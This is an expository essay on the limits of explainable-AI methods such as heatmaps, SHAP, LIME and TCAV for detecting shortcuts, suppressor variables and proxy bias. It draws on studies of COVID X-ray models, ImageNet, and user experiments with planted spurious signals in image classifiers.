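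These errors probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### The errors nobody saw

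We can't tell from the horse and X-ray cases how often heatmaps reveal shortcuts. A team that looks at heatmaps, notices nothing and releases a faulty model won't report a failure, because it doesn't know about one. Ten published discoveries could therefore come from inspections of ten faulty models or of a thousand.

The aeroplane padding is a rare recorded miss, and we know about it only because the same team later found the error by clustering. The COVID-19 papers suggest there were others. DeGrave and colleagues cite six reports of models trained on data that mixed up disease and source in this way. Three of the six mention explanations or interpretability in their titles, and one of these is called "DeepCOVIDeExplainer". These three teams presumably examined some explanations of their own models and still published the results.

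The people who found errors also had advantages that most users lack. Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts in heatmaps and had two models to compare. DeGrave and colleagues knew how the datasets had been assembled and suspected a shortcut before they made any saliency maps. Janizek told the Allen School that a model might seem to work well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only across many. A doctor who sees one heatmap per patient would have a much harder time noticing them.

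Researchers can count how many errors people miss by planting the errors themselves and showing the explanations to people who don't know the errors are there. They can also search a whole dataset systematically, so that finding a shortcut depends less on someone happening to open the right image.

### Searching a whole dataset

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they selected the five internal features of a neural network that contributed most to its predictions. Each feature is a unit that responds to some visual pattern, such as flowers or water. People looked at heatmaps and the images that activated each feature most strongly, then judged whether the pattern was part of the object.

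The researchers judged 630 of the 5,000 combinations of class and feature to be spurious, affecting 357 classes, more than a third of the total. The same feature could be legitimate in one class and spurious in another. For example, flowers are part of a daisy but not of a monarch butterfly. Because the researchers examined every class, their count includes classes where they found no spurious features, which collections of individual discoveries leave out. However, they examined only five features per class, and the count depends on what people could recognise in the images.

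The researchers then ranked the images in each affected class by how strongly the spurious patterns appeared, and tested 89 models on images from the top and bottom of the ranking. All the models were less accurate overall when the patterns were weak or absent, as in images of otters on land. This kind of test serves much the same purpose as testing at another hospital, but uses images the developer already has. The models also tended to do poorly on the same classes, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the training method.

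Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, tried to reduce the human work further. They argue that checking explanations one by one is infeasible and doesn't reveal which patterns keep recurring. For each class, they trained another model to predict when the image classifier would be wrong, and used it to make a heatmap of the features the classifier could safely rely on. If this heatmap differed enough from an ordinary one, the software flagged the image.

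Dammu and Shah's method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the test images in each of three datasets. Many of these flags repeated a few associations, such as tennis courts with racquets or railway tracks with trains, and some of the "train" images had no visible train. Dammu and Shah did not have people check all the flags, so we don't know what share were real errors. They also warn that their method may accept a shortcut as legitimate if the data contains no counterexamples. The COVID-19 datasets came close to this, because the source of an X-ray matched the diagnosis perfectly.

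Some shortcuts, such as the sharpness of an X-ray, belong to the whole image, so they have no location for a heatmap to highlight. LIME cannot attribute a sepia tone to any patch for the same reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", models designed to detect one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can distinguish COVID-19 cases from other cases, the property differs between the two groups and a diagnostic model could use it. This method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists.

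The same detectives found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals. That result applies only to the properties the detectives were designed for and to the datasets as their curators assembled them. DeGrave and colleagues took the COVID-19 cases for their second dataset from one of the three, the Valencian collection BIMCV, and combined them with other patients' X-rays from a different collection. The networks they trained on this combined dataset still performed much worse on outside data.

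## A small model whose weights mislead an attentive reader

The researchers who found the copyright tags and hospital markings had to edit pictures to check their heatmaps. A linear model with two or three features doesn't need this check, because anyone can read its weights and redo its arithmetic by hand. But someone reading the weights can still infer a bias that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

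### A feature that cancels noise

Suppose a model should predict $y$, and $d$ is a disturbance that has nothing to do with $y$. One feature mixes the two, $x_1 = y + d$, and another records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The perfect model is

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (y + d) - d = y$$

The weight of $x_2$ is −1, as large in magnitude as the weight of $x_1$, although $x_2$ is unrelated to $y$. A careful reader who plots $x_2$ against the outcome will find no pattern and may call it spurious. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues used examples like this in 2014 to warn against reading a linear model's weights as measures of importance.

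Let $y$ and $d$ each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Both features then average zero, so the usual SHAP contributions are simply $x_1$ and $-x_2$:

| $y$ | $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

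In the two middle rows, a SHAP chart attributes the whole prediction to $x_2$. But if a developer deletes $x_2$ and retrains, the new model has only $x_1$, which gives no clue to $y$ in the half of cases where it is 0. The message headers in the newsgroup classifier predicted the class in the training data and failed elsewhere, whereas $x_2$ never predicts anything on its own.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model adjusts for age and gives it a weight. They add that a model may use a protected attribute in the same way, to remove that attribute's influence from other features.

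Imagine an employer that predicts job performance from supervisors' ratings, where supervisors give men one point more than women for the same work. If the employer has an unbiased measure of performance to train on, the best model takes the rating and subtracts one point for men. A critic who reads the weights sees a penalty for men, yet equally good men and women get equal predictions. If the employer deletes gender to make the model fairer, the men's extra point returns. (Whether the law lets an employer use gender like this is a separate question.)

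Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case, in which the noise in the two features is only partly shared. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With $c = 0.8$, $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 1$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the only informative feature. This ratio depends partly on the choice of units. If the developer first rescales both features to the same spread, the ratio drops to about 0.76, which would still make the suppressor look important. After this rescaling, the ratio is always below 1 in this family of models.

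Wilming and colleagues then calculated that several common explanation methods, including gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, give this model's suppressor a non-zero score. So does permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy falls. The methods that give it zero all use the correlations in the data. The simplest, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the four-row example, that covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies Haufe's method to a 400-by-400 matrix of brain connections.

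Editing the input, as the image researchers did, does not distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the prediction, just as adding a copyright tag changed "car" to "horse". *Feature salience* (2026) applies this to watermarks. A model may use a watermark only to remove unwanted variation. Such a model need not do worse on images without a watermark, and "correcting" it could reduce accuracy for no benefit. To tell the two apart, a developer has to check in the data whether the watermark appears more often with one class than with the others.

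### One effect spread over several proxies

Suppressors can make a harmless feature look bad. A large effect can also look small when several features carry the same information.

The lender's score in the opening example adds 4 points for every 10,000 of income. Suppose the lender's past decisions put women at a 6-point disadvantage. Gender is not in the data, but three yes-or-no features almost always coincide with it: a first name from a certain list, a magazine subscription and purchases at a particular clothing shop. Any three penalties on these features that add up to 6 points produce nearly the same scores.

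The training method decides how to divide them. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, a practice called regularisation, which makes a model less sensitive to quirks in the data. A common version, ridge regression, penalises the sum of the squared weights:

| Penalties on the three proxies | Sum of squares |
|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 36 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 18 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 12 |

Ridge regression therefore spreads the effect evenly across the three proxies. It also shrinks the total slightly, which we ignore here. In a chart sorted by size, income comes first at 4, and each proxy looks half as important at 2. But a woman with all three proxies loses 6 points and needs 15,000 more in income than a man to make up for it.

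If the lender notices the magazine subscription, deletes it and retrains, the other two penalties rise to 3 points each and the woman still loses 6 points. Deleting the clothing shop as well raises the first-name penalty to 6 points. Someone who tested the proxies by removing them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

Another common penalty, the lasso, uses the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 6 for every row of the table, so small accidents in the data determine which proxy gets the weight. Complex models can be unstable in a similar way. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that if a developer retrains a model 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. SHAP computes the right values for each model, but models that fit almost equally well rank interchangeable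 features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to one model may not hold after retraining.

One remedy is to score the three proxies together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. This requires knowing which features belong in a group. An auditor who knows the applicants' gender could look for features that coincide with it, but could also skip the attributions and compare the model's scores for men and women with equal incomes, which reveals the 6 points however the model divides them among the proxies.

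### Two Shapley values for the same person

The Shapley formula requires a prediction for a person when only some of their features are known, and there are two common ways to compute it. The interventional version fills in the missing features from the whole population, ignoring what the known features imply about them. The conditional version fills them in from people who share the known values.

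Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The two features are jointly normal, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For one person, both features equal 1. The interventional and conditional versions differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is not. In that case, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0 in the interventional version and 0.8 in the conditional version.

| What is known | Interventional prediction | Conditional prediction |
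|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the two possible orders, the interventional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0)\bigr] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0-0)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\bigr] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.4$$

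Now let $x_1$ be an applicant's income and $x_2$ the share of people in their district who belong to the ethnic majority. The interventional value of 0 is the right one for an auditor checking whether the lender's formula itself uses the district, because moving the applicant to another district without changing their income would not change the score. That 0 would mislead an auditor checking whether scores vary with ethnicity. The conditional value of 0.4 shows that the district carries information about the score, although it does not show whether the lender is justified in using income.

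The conditional value also understates the disparity. People whose district has $x_2 = 1$ score 0.8 above average, but the Shapley formula gives $x_2$ only half of that because it splits the credit between $x_2$ and income. Comparing average scores gives the 0.8 directly.

The conditional version doesn't solve the suppressor problem either. For the person with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$ in the earlier table, neither value alone is informative about $y$, but together they determine it, so each feature gets 0.5. Wilming and colleagues show that the conditional version credits the suppressor in their general model too.

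They also report that Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version in principle but assumed that features are independent to save computation. Other researchers have since defended the interventional version on its merits, because the conditional one can credit features that the model never uses. An auditor can't tell from a chart labelled only "SHAP" which version produced it.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which only one feature is relevant to a prediction, yet that feature has a SHAP score of 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that existing SHAP implementations should not be used where rigour is essential, and proposes a new, logic-based definition of the scores to fix the problem.

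### An impossibility result and its limits

The problems so far have come from correlations between features. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found a problem that arises even with a single feature. They asked whether a feature's score shows how the model would respond to a small change in that feature, for example whether an X-ray model is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark.

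Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that the comparison data include values outside the small range under study. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

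A model with one feature shows why the scores fail. Suppose the person's feature value is 5, the model's prediction for that person is 3, and the comparison data are split evenly between 0 and 10. Completeness requires the score to equal 3 minus the average of the model's predictions at 0 and 10.

| Prediction between 4 and 6 | Predictions at 0 and 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
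| Flat at 3 | 0 and 0 | 3 |
| Rises from 1 to 5 | 1 and 5 | 0 |
| Rises from 1 to 5 | 0 and 0 | 3 |

A model that ignores small changes can get a score of 0 or 3, and so can one that responds strongly to them. The score depends on predictions for cases far from this person, and someone can alter those predictions without changing the ones for nearby cases.

The theorem states this as a limit on any test that uses only the score. Let sensitivity be the probability that the test flags a model that does respond to the feature, and specificity the probability that it clears a model that does not, each for the least favourable model. Then

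$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both and reaches the same limit. So without further knowledge about the model, someone who reads SHAP scores to find spurious features has no guarantee of doing better than chance.

That guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions may do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted if the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than that on tabular data, but no method did on images.

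These results are compatible with the discovery of the copyright tags. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel. People who read heatmaps look for bright regions instead, and Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for regions that recurred across many pictures. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions give the exact effect of a change, or to gradients when the change is tiny.

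*Sum-of-Parts* criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for relying on complicated functions and suggesting no clear way forward. However, the functions in the table above need only a few straight pieces, and Bilodeau and colleagues do suggest changing the feature many times and observing the model's output. If the output can change by no more than the input does, and the auditor is looking for a shift of more than 0.01 when one feature moves by up to 0.05, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of revealing it. Five trials have at least a 92% chance, and the test produces no false positives. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten watermark pixels, which is feasible for software but not for a person reading charts.

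### Should an explanation have to pass a test?

Haufe and colleagues blame these problems on how researchers develop explanation methods. They say researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, without defining what a correct explanation would be. They want developers to establish what users need to know, state that as a formal problem, design a method to solve it, and test the method both mathematically and on artificial data where the right answer is known. Developers would work on secondary qualities such as robustness only after these steps.

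They offer one such test, the statistical association property. A method passes if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome, so it must give a suppressor zero. Most popular methods fail, and the readable curves of a generalized additive model can fail too, even though they are the model itself. So in the pneumonia case, a strange curve might in principle have been cancelling noise in another variable, and nobody could rule that out from the curve alone.

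Members of the group have since extended the covariance correction to non-linear models with PatternGAM and PatternLocal, the second described in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). They have also built datasets, including brain scans with artificial lesions and texts balanced by gender, so that researchers know in advance which parts should matter. In an April 2026 revision of their paper, Haufe and colleagues concede that such benchmarks can expose a bad method but only partly validate a good one, because no artificial dataset covers every real situation.

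The main objection to the association test is that an explanation can pass it and still hide what the model does. In the suppressor example, a method that passes gives $x_2$ a score of 0, even though a clerk who mistypes $x_2$ will change the prediction. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs different information from a regulator who suspects discrimination, and that no single explanation serves both.

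Some features also matter only in combination. Suppose two gene variants occur independently, each in half the population, and a disease strikes people who have exactly one of them. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so a method that passes the test must score both as unimportant, even though together they determine who falls ill. *cc-Shapley* (2026) agrees that suppressors mislead common methods but argues that examining features one by one is not enough. It calls for explanations that account for how the features cause one another, but an auditor may not have the causal knowledge this requires.

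It is also hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and the extent may differ considerably between fields, according to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). Wilming and colleagues add that real suppressors may sometimes be partly related to the outcome, in which case their correct score is unclear.

### What 200 readers inferred from a bar chart

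All these problems can mislead even a reader who understands what the numbers mean. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether ordinary users understand them. They recruited 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Half saw explanations of a logistic regression, and half saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models are simple enough for the explanations to be exact, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any misreading.

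Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, including a bar chart of feature importance. For the logistic regression, the chart used the absolute sizes of the weights, so it showed how much each feature affected the predicted risk but not in which direction. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement could be checked against the explanation, such as that glucose was the most important factor. The other went beyond what the explanation showed, such as that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes.

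Of the participants shown the bar chart, 68% judged the checkable statement correctly, compared with 50% of those shown the model's full equation or tree. The bar chart group did much worse on the statement about direction, where the right answer was that they could not tell. The best result on this kind of question was only 39%, among participants shown a sentence describing what change would have altered the prediction, and the bar chart group did significantly worse. Across all eight statements, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times on average, although it was the right answer four times. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who saw that they couldn't.

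Some participants may have answered from general knowledge rather than from the chart, since many people know that a high body mass index is associated with diabetes. That would make the study a weaker test of how people read an unfamiliar chart. Relying on prior knowledge is also risky in an audit, where readers have expectations of their own. A chart of absolute weights for the employer's model would show the size of the gender weight without its sign. Many readers would probably assume that the model lowered women's scores, when it actually subtracts a point from men to undo the supervisors' favouritism.

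## Planted errors and whether users reject the faulty model

In two papers, Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted errors in image models and checked separately whether an explanation shows the error and whether people who see the explanation reject the model. The heatmaps often highlighted the planted error, but the people who looked at them seldom rejected the model.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

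In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a set of photographs against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. To confirm that it had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals. It classified 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training.

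They then made heatmaps with 15 methods, including gradients, LIME and SHAP, and compared each with an ideal heatmap that highlighted the whole background and none of the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal heatmap, which weighted the background by what the same method highlighted when no animal was present. High scores are easier to get on the second test because it uses each method's own output, but most methods highlighted the background in both.

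Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a fictional company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The heatmaps came from three methods: plain gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image; and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

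For a sound model, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods. For the model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that this model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in a field they know nothing about. Because everyone saw heatmaps, the study can't show how people would have rated the models from predictions alone.

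### Tags, stripes and blur

The bamboo and the sky, like the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' study, took up much of the picture. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted smaller or fainter signals and asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for.

The researchers used hand X-rays, which radiologists use to assign a child to one of five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the images of one class. In the hand X-rays, this added signal marked children before puberty. Networks trained on these images could learn the signal instead of the anatomy.

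To verify that a network had done so, the researchers took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many it now assigned to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network predicts for image $x$, and $j$ is the marked class. If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes 180 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

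### What the heatmaps showed

With a faulty and a sound network for each signal, the researchers could measure three things about a heatmap method:

- **Known signal:** on an image with the tag, how closely does the faulty network's heatmap match an ideal one that highlights only the tag? A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** on an image without the tag, how similar are the heatmaps of the faulty and the sound network? A high score is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would then warn a user who has only untagged images.
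- **False alarm:** on an image with the tag, how closely does the sound network's heatmap match the faulty network's, or the ideal one? A high score is bad, because the sound network ignores the tag.

Besides the three methods from the earlier study, they tested guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that lets only positive signals pass back from the output to the pixels. The scores for the hand X-rays, again on the structural similarity index, were:

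| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm, against faulty network | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
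| Blur: false alarm, against faulty network | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On that scale, all four methods showed the tag at least moderately well when it was in the picture, but none showed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

The tag also appeared in the heatmaps of networks that ignored it. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's gradient map scored 0.65 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, and the sound network's scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the sound network's map scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. Shared blank areas may account for part of this similarity, so the exact values are hard to interpret. Still, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

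Guided backpropagation was the best method at showing a known tag and the worst for false alarms. In the 2020 study, its maps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers. This suggests that the maps depend little on what the network has learned, so they are likely to outline a tag whether or not the network uses it.

The scores for untagged images are harder to judge. Three of the methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and the sound network. A user normally couldn't notice this difference, because they would have no sound copy of the network for comparison and would see only one map of an ordinary hand. Two sound networks would also produce somewhat different maps, and the paper's tables don't show how much they would differ.

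The researchers therefore advise using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, by choosing images that contain it and computing the heatmap for the class it seems to indicate. Someone who suspects a tag could also test it without a heatmap, by pasting it onto other images and checking whether the predictions change.

### Explanations by concept and by training image

Heatmaps show where a model looks, but a user may want to ask about something with a name, such as a tag or a wrist bone. The researchers tested a method for this called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which works as follows:

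1. The user collects images that show the concept and others that don't.
2. The software records the network's internal activations for both sets and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights form a direction, $v$, that stands for the concept.
3. For each image of a class, the software calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score.

The sensitivity in step 3 is $\nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$, where $a$ is the image's activations and $h_k$ maps them to the score for class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of images in class $k$ for which this sensitivity is positive.

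For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six medically relevant regions, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, for use as concepts. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, TCAV showed that the faulty networks relied on them. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. Sound networks did not appear to rely on the planted signals, so TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But when the list contained only medical concepts, the researchers found no significant difference between the scores of faulty and sound networks, so a user who hadn't thought to test for a tag would have seen nothing wrong.

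Software can also propose concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping them. When the researchers tried one such method, it put the tag in its own segment in only a quarter of the examples, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The remaining method ranks training images by influence, meaning how much the error on a given test image would change if a training image were given more weight. If the test image and all the top-ranked training images have a tag, the user may become suspicious, but this again depends on choosing a tagged test image. A common quality check for these rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose when the network was faulty, because the tagged images all came from one class, so a developer who relied on the check would have become more confident in the faulty network.

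### What 200 people recommended

The researchers recruited 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. They warned one randomly chosen group that a model might rely on spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw an explanation of one of three kinds. The median recommendations were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
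|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated both models 4, so they had not noticed the fault. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model 3 and the sound one 4. People who saw influential training images rated both models 3, which suggests they were generally cautious and had not detected the fault.

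Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV users who had been warned rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. The table gives a reason to doubt that the warning helped them recognise the fault, because it lowered both models' ratings by one point, from 3 to 2 for the faulty model and from 4 to 3 for the sound one. Among people who saw only predictions, the warning lowered the sound model's rating and left the faulty model's at 4. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the full distributions might show a clearer difference between the two models.

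### Doubt and rejection

The paper's title is qualified by "may" and limited to unknown signals, but it still gives a bleaker impression than the ratings do. Three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 among users who had not been warned, and the paper reports all three results as statistically significant. With heatmaps and concept scores, the sound model's rating stayed at 4, so those explanations helped people distinguish the models, though not enough for most to reject the faulty one.

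A drop in rating from 4 to 3 could be enough for a hospital to catch the error if it tests a model further whenever its reviewers are unsure, but a hospital that goes ahead unless someone objects will install the model anyway.

People may also notice a fault and accept it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of those who gave the dog classifier a 3 may have seen the planted signal and decided it did little harm in a program that names dog breeds. A recommendation score therefore depends on both whether people noticed the fault and how serious they thought it was.

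The result also depends on the signal. In the 2020 study, unwarned users of SmoothGrad gave the background model a median rating of 2, while users of the same method gave the faulty model a 3 in 2022. The 2022 test of unknown signals was especially hard on heatmaps because it assumed that users see only images without the signal. In contrast, the copyright tag in Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse photographs was common enough that anyone who looked through many of them would have seen it.

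The paper draws conclusions about practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. Experts might do better, although the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied missed most of the faults in their data.

### An ideal heatmap that made little difference

If people fail because heatmaps are inaccurate, a perfect heatmap should help them. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 43 people who had some machine learning experience, one of whom they later excluded. For each of 12 pictures, participants said which of two models was more likely to be right. One model detected buses and trains, and the researchers had trained the other on cars, vans and trucks by deliberately mislabelling the data.

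Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad or from GradCAM, which builds its map from one of the network's last layers. Others saw artificial heatmaps that the researchers drew by simple rules, so that the difference between the two models' maps always revealed the answer. Some groups saw heatmaps only on the practice pictures, and others also saw them on the test pictures.

People were right 67.8% of the time without heatmaps and 75.6% of the time when they saw the ideal heatmaps throughout, a difference that could easily be chance. With SmoothGrad, accuracy was 80.0% when the maps appeared only during practice and 48.9% when they appeared throughout. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, neither SmoothGrad result differed significantly from the result without heatmaps. Each group had only about six people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

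The written answers are more informative. When asked how the two models differed, 5 of the 12 people with ideal heatmaps mentioned that one of them mistook cars for buses and trains, compared with only 1 of the 6 without heatmaps and 3 of the 24 with real ones. The ideal heatmaps seem to have drawn attention to the fault, though this did not clearly improve people's choices.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change the bus-and-train detector's answer. When the detector had found no bus or train, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the 6 people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern, compared with 3 of the 24 who had real heatmaps. One person with GradCAM maps proposed instead that the model struggled with vehicles at certain angles. People who had a heatmap to interpret for each picture seem to have paid less attention to the pattern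 across pictures.

Uninformative explanations can also leave people worse at predicting a model's decisions than no explanations would. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this result from experiments in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions, in one case for a model biased by photographs of huskies and wolves.

### Sorting the pictures instead

Sixt and colleagues compared explanations with a much simpler method, which was to show the model's inputs sorted by its outputs. They generated images of two imaginary animals built from blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. They made colour and block shape vary with the species, and trained a network on the images.

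The researchers had generated the images, so they could change one attribute at a time and record the effect on the network. Changing the legs reversed 42% of its predictions, changing the colour 7%, the shape 4% and the background 3%. They counted shape as relevant and background as irrelevant, despite the similar percentages, because changes in shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while changes in the background pushed it either way at random.

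In the main study, 240 people without prior knowledge of the animals judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw 50 images in columns, from those the network was certain were Peeky to those it was certain were Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, in which software gradually altered an image until the network's answer changed. A third saw concepts that software had discovered automatically, shown as highlighted regions in example images. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 192 sets of answers:

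| Attribute | Relevant? | Correct with sorted images | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so the concept explanations misled people. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the software often highlighted the whole animal, which could have indicated its colour, shape or legs. Heatmaps are similarly ambiguous when two features occupy the same pixels, such as race and gender in a photograph of a face.

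Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but they also misled 12 participants into thinking the background mattered, because the software slightly changed the background along with the relevant attributes. Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images.

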